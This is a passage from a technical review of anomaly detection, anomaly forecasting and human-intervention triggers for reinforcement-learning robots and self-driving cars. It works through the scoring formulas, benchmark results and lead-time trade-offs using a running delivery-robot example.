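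Some researchers define an anomaly by its consequences instead. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, studied a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They call a picture anomalous if the controller will eventually leave the runway from the position where it was taken. They calculated these positions in a simulator for 12 combinations of runway, time of day and cloud cover, and trained a classifier on 20,000 labelled pictures from each. They then tested it at a time of day absent from the training data and at five airports, two of which were also new to it. The classifier caught 90% to 97% of the anomalous pictures, depending on the airport and the clouds. It flagged one view by day but not the same view at night, when the runway lights helped the controller find its position.

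This definition would classify the staircase correctly, but it requires a realistic simulator and a description of failure before training starts. Most anomaly scores require only the reference set, which makes them attractive for dangers that nobody has listed.

### Scoring the present state or transition

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) presents the common anomaly scores in a single notation. At each step $t$, the detector examines $x_t$, which may be a state, a state with an action, or a transition from one state to the next. A larger score $z_t$ means stronger evidence of an anomaly.

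**Reconstruction error.** An *autoencoder* is a neural network with two parts. The encoder $f$ compresses the input to a short list of numbers, and the decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the input from them. The score is the error of the rebuilt version:

$$z_t = \lVert x_t - g(f(x_t)) \rVert^2$$

After training on the reference set alone, the network should rebuild familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The typical failure is that a powerful autoencoder also rebuilds some unfamiliar things well. A network that has learned to rebuild dark doorways might rebuild an open floor hatch almost perfectly. The network can also raise false alarms. Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner note in *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* that reconstructive methods treat any deviation from normality as anomalous, so the network could flag white walls because they differ greatly from the reference pictures.

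**Distance and density.** The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the average of the reference set, relative to how much the set varies in each direction:

$$z_t = (x_t - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x_t - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the reference set and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. Suppose the detector uses only the average brightness of the picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is negligible. The grey corridor has a mean brightness of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The white corridor, at 0.8, scores $(0.3/0.05)^2 = 36$. The open hatch darkens the picture to 0.3 and scores $(0.2/0.05)^2 = 16$. Both are clear anomalies, but the white corridor, which is harmless, scores more than twice as high as the open hatch.

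The formula assumes that normal data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. A *kernel density estimate* drops this assumption. It places a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ reference points $x_i$ and scores an input by how little the bumps overlap there:

$$z_t = -\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_h(x_t - x_i)\right)$$

Mittag and colleagues warn that this works poorly with a badly chosen width or with many dimensions, and a camera picture has one dimension for every pixel value. Detectors therefore often measure distance between *features*, the numbers in a later layer of a trained network. In their paper on traffic lights, Rajendran and colleagues divide each feature's deviation from its mean by its standard deviation, then average the results. Their formula keeps the sign of each deviation, so a feature far above its mean can cancel one far below, and a very strange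 picture could score close to zero. Taking absolute values would avoid this.

**Ensemble disagreement.** Train $M$ models on different random samples of the reference set, let each predict the next state, and measure how far their predictions $\hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1}$ lie from their average $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \hat{s}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

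The models tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful and different ones where data are scarce. The score is therefore a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but it is not a probability. Models with the same design and similar data can also make the same mistake. If they all predict that the floor continues past the edge of the hatch, the score stays low.

**Error of a dynamics model.** Another approach is to predict the next state and compare the prediction with what happens. The best-known version is PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. Each of its $M$ networks draws $K$ possible next states, and the score is the error of the closest one:

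$$z_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2$$

This score can detect a slippery floor that looks like any other, because the robot slides farther than predicted. It depends on a well-trained dynamics model, and it can miss anomalies, since one draw that is close by chance is enough for a low score. It also can't be used to block the action being evaluated, because the formula includes the actual next state $s_{t+1}$, which is available only after the robot acts. Ensemble disagreement uses only predictions, so a program can compute it for a proposed action before the robot takes it.

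### How well the scores work

Researchers call this task *out-of-distribution detection*. They usually test a detector by changing a simulated environment while a trained agent is running, then checking whether the detector's score rises. The usual measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen step after the change scores higher than a randomly chosen step before it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups of steps perfectly.

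*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes physical parameters in simple control tasks and corrupts the images in visual ones. Of the three uncertainty methods compared, ensembles detected these changes best.

Three years later, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that existing tests left out important faults that are correlated over time. The noise in those tests was independent from one step to the next, whereas a smudge on a lens distorts every picture in the same way. They also distinguished *sensory* anomalies, such as the smudge, which change only what the agent observes, from *semantic* ones, such as a freshly waxed floor, which change how the environment behaves.

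Their new tests began with an agent trained under independent noise. At a random point in an episode, they kept the strength of the noise the same but made each value depend on earlier ones. PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for sensory anomalies and 0.57 for semantic ones. This fits their explanation that correlated noise may barely affect any single transition and so be noticeable only over a longer sequence.

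Nasvytis and colleagues therefore built DEXTER, which examines the last ten steps together. It computes 794 statistics for each state variable and scores them with *isolation forests*, which measure how quickly random cuts separate one data point from the rest. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reduces these statistics to two, the average over the window and the similarity of the latest value to the earlier ones. Training DEEDEE took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

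The table averages the AUROC values that Aljaafari and colleagues report. The noise tests use Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target. The other tests use Reacher and Pusher, in which an arm pushes an object.

| Alteration | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in observations (12 tests) | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself (12 tests) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
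| Minor change to actions, body mass or forces (10 tests) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Severe change to actions, body mass or forces (10 tests) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

DEEDEE is an impressive simplification, though its lead over PEDM is less complete than the paper claims. It scored 0.82 to PEDM's 0.87 in Reacher with strong noise, one of the 12 tests with noisy observations that the paper says it won. Which detector does better also depends on the fault. PEDM does best on severe changes, where it averaged 0.96 in the earlier Cartpole tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. They suggest combining the two kinds of detector, which seems sensible because a robot may have both a smudged lens and a jammed wheel.

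A detector with a high AUROC can still raise the alarm too late to be useful. Nasvytis and colleagues also measured how many steps each detector took to declare an anomaly, after setting the alarm so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger it. In Reacher, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe external force, but took about 200 steps to raise the alarm, roughly the whole episode. DEXTER took between 13 and 23 steps to detect correlated sensor noise in Cartpole, far fewer than PEDM. At five actions per second and 1.5 metres per second, however, the delivery robot would travel between four and seven metres in that many steps.

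Another possible weakness of both benchmarks is that each alteration lasts until the end of the episode, so altered steps tend to come later than normal ones. A score that rises during an episode regardless of any alteration would therefore appear to have some ability to detect them. Mittag and colleagues' 2026 benchmark guards against this by comparing altered and normal runs at the same time steps. It also applies faults in actions or dynamics while the agent is running, because the agent's response to a fault changes where it goes next.

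One study tested eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Several detectors accurately identified corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions remained difficult to detect. Delays are hard to detect because a delayed picture looks normal but shows an earlier moment. If the robot's camera lags by half a second, the robot will be 0.75 metres closer to the stairs than the picture suggests, a gap equal to its entire braking distance. The test results come from one trained agent in one game, so they may not carry over to robots.

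None of these benchmarks measures how dangerous an anomaly is, although Nasvytis and colleagues did set the strength of their noise by how much it reduced the agent's reward. Light noise reduced it by about 1% and strong noise by about 50%, so a detector that catches light noise has found something almost harmless. The tests also leave out the distribution shift that training causes, because the agents had already finished learning.

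### Does a novelty alarm stop the agent from learning?

A novelty alarm goes off in the states that exploration is meant to reach. Suppose the delivery robot's reference set covers only the ground floor. When the robot leaves the lift on the second floor, everything it sees is anomalous. If a program blocks every anomalous action, no pictures from the second floor will enter the reference set, and the floor will stay anomalous. A perfect novelty alarm used this way would confine the agent to what it has already seen, which defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning.

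The traffic-light paper by Rajendran and colleagues uses a distance score for the opposite purpose. It sends pictures far from the training data to a person for labelling, since the model is likely to learn most from them. The two uses conflict because new data are most valuable in unfamiliar states, where the agent also has the least evidence that it is safe.

The conflict is less severe if the alarm only calls the overseer, who can look down the second-floor corridor and let the robot continue. The overseer still gets many calls early in training, when the reference set is small. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce them.

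One approach is to have a person sort the outliers. In Rajendran and colleagues' proposal for driving, a detector first searches the existing data for unusual samples, and a person marks each as correct or erroneous. The correct samples go into the agent's training data. The erroneous ones are used with a model of the environment to predict future anomalies, and the agent considers the predicted score when it explores. The white corridor would no longer be a problem once someone had marked it as correct.

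This is a good answer for harmless surprises already in the data. But nobody can sort a picture of the second floor before the robot has been there. The person also sees only what the detector picks out, so they may never get to judge the familiar staircase. The proposal is a position paper and has no results showing how often either gap would matter.

Another approach is to combine novelty with an estimate of risk. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), recent robot policies can often cope with brief, mild unfamiliarity, so its system combines a novelty score with another indication of failure. To measure novelty, it trains a network on data from successful runs to match the outputs of a second, frozen network. The two networks' outputs diverge on unfamiliar observations. For road vehicles, *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive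 Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines the shift in observations, the time to collision and a check on the steering into one risk score.

The way the novelty and risk scores are combined determines which states set off an alarm. If the alarm requires both, the robot can drive past the white walls without triggering it, but a familiar staircase will not trigger it either. If either score is enough, the staircase triggers the alarm, but so do the white walls. Risk alone would handle both cases if the risk estimate were accurate, but a learned estimate is least trustworthy in unfamiliar states. Novelty may therefore be more useful for showing when a human should check the risk estimate.

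The risk estimate can have gaps of its own. In the traffic-light paper, a person rates how serious a misclassification would be, from negligible to fatal, and notes any visible factors that might cause one, such as bad weather. The *criticality score* is

$$C = s\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k e_k$$

where $s$ is the severity, $f_k$ is 1 if factor $k$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $e_k$ is the weight of that factor. If the person sees no such factor, the sum is zero, and so is the criticality, even when a mistake would be fatal. A well-lit staircase would score nothing. The formula may suit its intended use, which is to choose pictures for labelling alongside scores for ambiguity, uncertainty and diversity. It would be a poor basis for deciding when to stop a robot.

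The reference set can also grow as training proceeds. Bogdoll points out that a detected anomaly stops being an anomaly once it joins the training data. Rajendran and colleagues describe a way to expand the reference set for the model that predicts a person's ratings of ambiguity and severity. Cases the model predicts correctly go into a "familiarity buffer", and cases it predicts incorrectly go into an "unfamiliarity buffer". When the unfamiliarity buffer is full, the model trains on both, and the most varied examples from the two form the new familiarity buffer. The old examples guard against catastrophic forgetting. The robot system in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) also keeps learning during deployment. It trains its error predictor on human interventions, without waiting for explicit failures.

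Updating the reference set can also lower the scores of states the robot has learned nothing about. In the brightness example, suppose we add pictures of the white corridor, equal in number and spread to those of the grey one. The mean brightness rises to 0.65, and the variance grows from 0.0025 to 0.025. The white corridor's score drops from 36 to 0.9, as intended, but the open hatch's score also drops, from 16 to 4.9, although the robot has learned nothing about hatches. A brightness of 0.65, which the robot has never seen, now scores zero. A density estimate would handle the two separate groups better, but no score can correct for a reference set that contains the wrong states. If the robot automatically adds every state it survives, five hundred lucky passes along the edge of the stairs will make the edge look normal, so someone still has to judge which passes were correct.

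## Predicting an anomaly before it happens

A detector that reacts only once the delivery robot has reached an anomalous state may leave no time to respond. At 1.5 metres per second the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, so an alarm raised when it is half a metre from the stairs cannot prevent the fall. The overseer needs *lead time*, the time between a warning and the event it warns of. An *anomaly predictor* is meant to provide it by estimating, before the robot acts, how anomalous the action's consequences will be.

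### The 2022 design

Rajendran and colleagues built their proposal for autonomous driving around such a predictor. They assumed that bad demonstrations make a policy less safe, that a vehicle cannot feasibly do all its exploring alone, and that training from scratch is impractical because it takes too long and involves unsafe exploration. Training therefore begins with a *non-exploratory* phase, using historical data or human demonstrations. After a person sorts the outliers in this data, the correct samples train the policy, and the erroneous ones, together with a model of the environment's dynamics, train the anomaly predictor.

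The resulting model is closer to a failure predictor than an anomaly detector because it learns from errors that a person has confirmed, such as the delivery robot's thirty stops with one wheel over the top step. This should reduce false alarms about harmless anomalies, but recordings of careful drivers may contain very few errors to learn from.

In the *exploratory* phase, the agent considers the predicted anomaly score when choosing how to act in the environment. The predictor uses previous camera frames and states. Slides that Rajendran and colleagues presented in March 2022 show three variants of this phase.

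| Variant | Who chooses the action | Role of the "oracle", presumably the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe self-exploration | The agent takes the least risky action | None |
| Learning from intervention | The agent follows its own policy | Intervenes |
| Joint execution | The less risky of the two actors takes control | Supplies a second policy |

These variants would require very different amounts of human involvement. Safe self-exploration needs no overseer once the predictor is ready. Learning from intervention needs someone to watch, unless the predictor's warnings determine when to call them, which the slides leave open. Joint execution depends on what the overseer would do at every step, so either the overseer has to drive continuously alongside the agent or a model has to predict their actions.

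The rule for safe self-exploration is also incomplete. A robot that always took the least risky action would probably stay in the mailroom. A second rule must weigh risk against reward, perhaps by letting the agent choose freely among all actions below a certain risk score, but the slides do not include one. It is also unclear what the robot should do when every available action scores badly.

The dblp bibliographic index *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) lists the position paper by Rajendran and colleagues among the workshop's posters. The slides give criteria for a future evaluation (data quality and quantity, safety, performance and user trust), but there seems to be no published test of the complete design.

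The same four researchers did test a new kind of outlier detector the following year, in *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023). The detector is meant to find pictures that a classifier gets wrong with confidence. It flags a picture if the classifier's output has low entropy, meaning high confidence, and the picture's features lie far from those of the training data. The researchers trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of object, then showed it 759 pictures that other researchers had collected to mislead such networks.

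The network classified only about 11% of these pictures correctly, even after training on 4,000 labelled examples. Depending on the two thresholds, the detector flagged between 56 and 122 of the 759, or 7% to 16%. A robot would need a higher detection rate, though not all the rest are failures of the method, since an ordinary uncertainty monitor might catch the pictures the network was unsure about. The count also covers only the misleading pictures, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The experiment used single images, with no agent, actions or dynamics model, so it did not test the distinctive part of the 2022 design.

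### Rolling a model forward

The slides do not specify how to calculate the predicted score. A natural way is a *rollout*, in which a program applies the dynamics model repeatedly to simulate a short stretch of the future. Let $\hat f$ be a model that predicts the next state, $\pi$ the agent's policy, and $z$ an anomaly score for a single state. To evaluate action $a$ in the present state $s_t$, the program computes

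$$\hat s_0 = s_t,\qquad \hat s_1 = \hat f(s_t, a),\qquad \hat s_{k+1} = \hat f\big(\hat s_k, \pi(\hat s_k)\big)\ \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

and takes the worst score within a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$A_H(s_t,a) = \max_{1\le k\le H} z(\hat s_k)$$

The look-ahead system of Xu and colleagues has the same structure, with a set of Blockers in place of the anomaly score.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving towards the stairs at 1.5 metres per second and chooses an action every fifth of a second. In the recordings that a person has marked as correct, the driver always had at least 0.3 metres of floor to spare beyond the braking distance. If $d$ is the distance to the edge and $v$ the speed, the spare distance with braking at 1.5 metres per second squared is

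$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2\times 1.5}$$

Let the anomaly score be the shortfall, $z = \max(0,\ 0.3 - m)$. The robot is now 2.4 metres from the edge. The agent proposes "forward", and its policy would keep choosing "forward" after that.

| Predicted step | Distance to edge (m) | Spare distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.4 | 1.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
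| 4 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With a horizon of five steps, "forward" scores 0.15. Turning left into a side corridor scores zero, because the robot drives away from the stairs. Under safe self-exploration, the agent would therefore turn left. Under learning from intervention, it would keep going until the overseer stopped it. Under joint execution, the overseer would get control if their own next move scored zero.

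Without the rollout, the score stays at zero until the robot is 0.9 metres from the edge. The robot can then travel only another 0.15 metres, which takes a tenth of a second, before it is too late to brake. That may be enough time for an automatic brake, but a person can't react that quickly. The five-step rollout gives the same alarm 1.1 seconds before the last chance to brake.

### How far ahead to look

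Each additional step in this example adds 0.2 seconds of lead time, so a twenty-step horizon would give 4.1 seconds instead of 1.1. But after the first step, the model starts from its own predicted state, which already contains an error, and adds a new error to it.

Suppose that one prediction from a correct state is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and that a difference between two starting states grows by at most a factor of $L$ per step. If $e_k$ is the error after $k$ steps, then $e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \varepsilon$, and adding up the steps gives

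$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

for $L$ greater than 1. When $L$ equals 1, the bound is simply $\varepsilon H$. With a one-step error of 2 centimetres and $L = 1.1$, the predicted position could be wrong by 12 centimetres after five steps and by 1.15 metres after twenty. An error of 12 centimetres is tolerable when the required margin is 30. An error of 1.15 metres could turn a safe stop into a predicted fall, or hide a real one. This is a worst case, and errors will often partly cancel, but nobody can count on that beside a staircase.

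Longer rollouts also produce more false alarms, because the score is the maximum over all predicted steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, a five-step rollout would give a false alarm 4.9% of the time and a twenty-step rollout 18%. Errors in neighbouring steps tend to be correlated, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

Aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more data cannot remove, also matters more over a longer horizon. A rollout that predicts a single future either includes a colleague stepping out of the kitchen in the next four seconds or leaves that possibility out. Sampling many futures can include both outcomes, but designers then have to set the collision probability below which the system ignores the risk.

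Rajendran and colleagues propose keeping the erroneous samples, which should make the dynamics model more accurate near the edge. Thirty stops with a wheel over the top step provide data on how the robot moves when it is about to tip, which correct driving can't provide.

The prediction horizon should be long enough for the robot to stop and for whoever receives the warning to react, and little longer. Xu and colleagues found little added safety in looking further ahead than was needed to brake. But their planner acted automatically, whereas a person needs extra time, and the model has to stay accurate throughout that time.

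### Learning the forecast directly

A network can also learn from past outcomes whether trouble tends to follow a given state, without simulating what happens in between. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues works this way. It looks back over the agent's experience and labels a state as dangerous if a catastrophe followed within $k$ steps:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a catastrophe occurs within } k \text{ steps after } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

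The trained model gives its estimate in a single calculation rather than through a chain of predictions, where errors could compound. The value of $k$ sets the lead time, so with $k = 10$ the robot's fear model would predict two seconds ahead.

The labels are crude, however. If the robot falls down the stairs at full speed, its position 2.5 metres from the edge counts as dangerous, although it could still have stopped or turned there. Once the agent has learned to turn, the old label may be too pessimistic. Each fall also yields only ten dangerous examples.

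A *safety critic* replaces the fixed cutoff with a discount. It is a value function for harm. Let $c_k$ be 1 if the action at step $k$ causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let the episode end at the first catastrophe. The critic estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\,c_k \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8, a catastrophe that is sure to happen in five steps contributes 0.33 to the estimate, and one that is sure to happen in twenty steps contributes about 0.01. The discount factor therefore works like a soft horizon. Raising it gives earlier warnings but makes the estimate depend on events further away.

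The critic can learn from one transition at a time, because the risk of an action that does no immediate harm is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ times the expected risk of the next action. After a fall, the last "forward" action gets a risk of 1, and repeated training spreads risk back to the actions that led up to it. This uses rare catastrophes more efficiently than a fixed label does. But because the critic learns from its own estimates, errors can also spread backwards. There is also no risk to spread until the training data includes a catastrophe.

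Recovery RL uses estimates of this kind to decide when to take control away from the agent. *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk, 2024) describes it as having one policy that performs the task and another that specialises in recovering from dangerous situations. The system evaluates the risk of each proposed action, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk exceeds a threshold. In one example, it steers through a two-dimensional maze without touching the walls. An overseer could take over instead, and would be the better choice in situations that nobody has yet trained a recovery policy to handle.

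Kweider and colleagues look for warning signs in sequences of recent states instead. Their method, AnoSeqs, first trains an agent in a simulator, where accidents are harmless. It keeps the sequences in which the agent violated no safety rule, suffered no damage and did not end the episode by failing. A transformer, a kind of neural network that handles sequences, then learns to reconstruct these safe sequences. The anomaly score $\eta_t$ is the reconstruction error, weighted towards the steps the transformer reconstructs worst.

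When a new agent trains in the target environment, it loses reward for any sequence whose score exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} r_t^{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \eta_t \le \theta\\ r_t^{\text{orig}} - \beta\,\eta_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on safe sequences, so about one safe sequence in twenty would exceed it. They tested the method in three simulated tasks and compared it with TD3, the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The figures come from 100 tests after training. Cost is a count of events such as collisions or excessive speed.

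| Task | Cost, TD3 | Cost, AnoSeqs | Reward, TD3 | Reward, AnoSeqs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot runs below a speed limit | 471 | 418 | 1,431 | 1,189 |
| Point robot reaches a goal past hazards | 53.1 | 52.9 | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Car drives in traffic | 19.7 | 15.3 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The car's cost fell by 22%, a worthwhile reduction. In the runner task, cost fell by 11%, but reward also fell by 17%. The difference for the point robot is far too small to be meaningful, since the standard deviation of its cost was more than 17. The claim that AnoSeqs makes agents safer therefore has good support in the car task and some support in the runner task, but even in those tasks the agent is still far from zero harmful events.

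This is partly because AnoSeqs does not block actions. The agent enters the anomalous sequence, loses some reward and learns from the loss, like the penalised Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues, which never stopped causing catastrophes. The score also contains no explicit forecast. It gives advance warning only if danger usually begins with unusual behaviour, such as the robot swerving for a second before it reaches the stairs. A robot that drives smoothly over the edge would give no such sign until the end.

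### Lead times in simulated driving

Researchers who monitor self-driving cars have measured lead times directly. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presents SelfOracle, a tool for cars that steer by camera. It trains an autoencoder on pictures from normal driving, then tracks the reconstruction error during driving. It averages the error over several recent frames so that one odd picture doesn't set off an alarm. SelfOracle relies on conditions becoming visibly strange before the car crashes or leaves the road, and does not simulate the future as a rollout does.

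Three self-driving car models learned to drive from 124,638 images of human driving on three simulated tracks. The researchers then ran 72 two-lap simulations in changing light, rain, snow and fog, whose intensity rose and fell over a minute. Overall, SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance. The car covers about 80 metres in six seconds at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, but a driver should not expect that much warning, because six seconds was the longest lead time.

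Their scoring method makes the result more useful than a plain detection rate. They divided the recordings into short windows and reserved a reaction period just before each crash. SelfOracle got credit for an alarm only if it came in the window before that period, so an alarm as the car left the road would not have counted.

The table gives results for SelfOracle's variational autoencoder, its best detector by several measures, on two of the car models. The target is the false-alarm rate the researchers allowed for normal driving when they set the threshold.

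| Car model | Target | Misbehaviours predicted | False alarms, changed light or weather | False alarms, normal conditions | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 5% | 76% | 13.4% | 4.2% | 33% |
| DAVE-2 | 1% | 55% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 37% |
| Epoch | 5% | 76% | 14.5% | 4.9% | 32% |
| Epoch | 1% | 51% | 5.6% | 0.1% | 39% |

The last column omits the normal laps. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless windows that raised an alarm. In normal conditions, it was close to or below the target, so the method for setting the threshold worked as intended. In changed conditions, it was about three times the target or more. Most of these false alarms probably occurred because conditions such as rain looked unfamiliar, even though the car could handle them.

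Even with the stricter threshold, more than six in ten alarms in the changed conditions were false. Those conditions were chosen to cause trouble, and 8% of the windows for DAVE-2 preceded a misbehaviour. If only one window in 1,000 were dangerous, and the detector still caught 76% of the dangerous windows and flagged 4.2% of the others, only about one alarm in 56 would be correct, and the people responding to the alarms would soon stop expecting a real problem.

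The choice of autoencoder also mattered a great deal. A convolutional autoencoder, a common type for images, had an AUROC of 0.82 on DAVE-2 but caught only 3% of the misbehaviours at the looser threshold. It ranked dangerous windows above harmless ones fairly well, but nearly all its scores fell below the alarm level, a problem that AUROC alone would not have shown.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) examines the driving network as well as the picture. It computes an *attention map*, which shows how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the steering. The map tends to highlight the edges of the lane in normal driving, but may highlight more of the background before a failure. ThirdEye scores each map by its average intensity, its change since the previous frame, or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it.

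The change score, as the paper defines it, averages signed differences, so it has the same weakness as the distance score for traffic lights. If attention moved from the road to the trees but the total stayed the same, the score would be zero. The reconstruction score would not have this problem.

In more than 70 simulations with over 350 failures, ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of the failures, up to three seconds in advance. That was a 30% improvement on SelfOracle. The failures came from bad weather, poor light and networks that the researchers had deliberately damaged. ThirdEye caught on average 85% more of the failures from damaged networks than SelfOracle did. This makes sense, because a faulty network can drive off a sunny road that looks like the training pictures, where SelfOracle detects nothing unusual.

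It is tempting to read the two headline figures as a trade of lead time against accuracy, with 77% at six seconds and 98% at three. They do not establish one, since the tools work differently and the sets of failures differ. ThirdEye's advantage in false alarms is also hard to judge from its headline measure. Stocco and colleagues report an improvement of up to 49% in $F_3$, which combines the share of failures caught, $R$, with the share of alarms that are right, $P$:

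$$F_3 = \frac{10\,P\,R}{9P + R}$$

$F_3$ puts far more weight on catching failures than on avoiding false alarms. A detector with $R = 0.98$ and $P = 0.3$ scores 0.80, while one with $R = 0.77$ and $P = 0.6$ scores 0.75, even though the first gives more than two false alarms for every correct one. This may be the right priority for a monitor that only applies the brakes. If each alarm calls a person, though, false alarms interrupt that person needlessly, and $F_3$ gives little weight to this.

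Both tools monitored cars that had finished training. An agent that is still learning is closer to ThirdEye's damaged networks, since it makes mistakes in ordinary surroundings. That favours a monitor that examines the agent as well as the picture. However, ThirdEye compares each attention map with maps from normal driving by the same network, and a learning agent's network keeps changing. Someone would have to collect new maps of normal driving as training went on, and decide when the agent was driving well enough for its driving to count as normal.

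### Robots that learn from interventions

Robots working among people can't crash hundreds of times to provide training data, so their anomaly predictors have to learn from other data, such as human interventions. Among the systems built this way, the one in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* is one of the closest to what Rajendran and colleagues proposed. A dynamics model predicts future states, and a failure classifier predicts whether those states lead to failure. The system also uses the dynamics model to detect unfamiliar situations. Earlier systems detected failures and unfamiliar situations separately, and the researchers found that a shared model used data more efficiently and performed better overall.

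On the second floor, the failure classifier could recognise the staircase from earlier takeovers, and the check for unfamiliar situations could react to the open floor hatch. The Rajendran design handles the staircase well if someone has marked errors there, but it barely addresses the hatch.

Interventions also provide some lead time, because people usually act before the accident. If the overseer tends to take over one second before the robot would reach the stairs, a classifier trained on those moments will detect danger about one second ahead. Rolling the dynamics model forward can extend that lead time. However, a classifier trained on late takeovers will wrongly classify the moments before them as safe.

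A successful takeover also leaves no way to find out whether it was necessary. A robot that the overseer turned away three metres from the stairs might have turned by itself. Lead times for such a predictor are therefore much harder to measure than SelfOracle's, which the researchers could check against crashes they had allowed to happen. A predictor that always agrees with the overseer may only have learned when the overseer gets nervous, and Yin and colleagues gave a similar caution about their pedal data.

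The forecast must also be computed quickly enough to use. A half-second calculation would take almost half of the 1.1 seconds that the five-step rollout gained. The University of Ottawa thesis *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* compared several models for predicting imminent safety violations and found that the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network for forecasting time series, performed best while requiring an acceptable amount of computation.

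*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) goes beyond prediction by training an intervention agent to decide when to interrupt a robot's policy, which corrective action to take and when to hand control back, all of which earlier systems generally left to the operator. The agent learns at the same time as the policy it supervises, so it is likely to be least reliable at the start of training, when the robot's exploration is also most dangerous. A person can still take over if the agent fails to act, but only if they are paying attention.

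## Deciding when to call the human

A rule called the *trigger* turns an anomaly score into a call for intervention. The trigger can also be a person who watches the robot and decides when to take over. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls the first arrangement *robot-gated requests* and the second *human-gated takeover*. Researchers developed most of the triggers below for imitation learning, but the same rules can be used with a reinforcement learning agent because a trigger only decides who is in control.

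### Triggers operated by the person

Both arrangements grew out of DAgger, a 2011 imitation algorithm in which the robot acts and an expert labels each state it reaches with the right action. In one version, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the robot's action or the expert's takes effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) objected in *HG-DAgger* that people steer badly under these conditions, because a driver whose car responds to the wheel only some of the time perceives a lag and may start to overcorrect. HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger") therefore gives the expert full control from when they take over until they hand it back.

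This trigger has no threshold to set, and the overseer can use information the robot lacks. For example, they might hear a colleague coming round the corner before the camera shows anything. But the overseer has to watch all the time, so they can't look after many robots at once. Kelly and colleagues add in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

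Takeovers can also provide a threshold for an automatic trigger. Kelly and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks to drive and defined its "doubt" as how much the networks disagreed about the action. They logged the doubt at every takeover and set the threshold at the mean of the last quarter of the log. In a simulated drive around stationary cars, the trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states above this threshold as from states below it. It also left the road 20 times as often.

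The threshold therefore separated harder states from easier ones, but the researchers used it only to assess the finished policy. Because the threshold is an average, about half of those takeovers happened below it if the logged values were spread evenly around it. A system that used it to decide when to call the human would have missed them.

### Triggers operated by the machine

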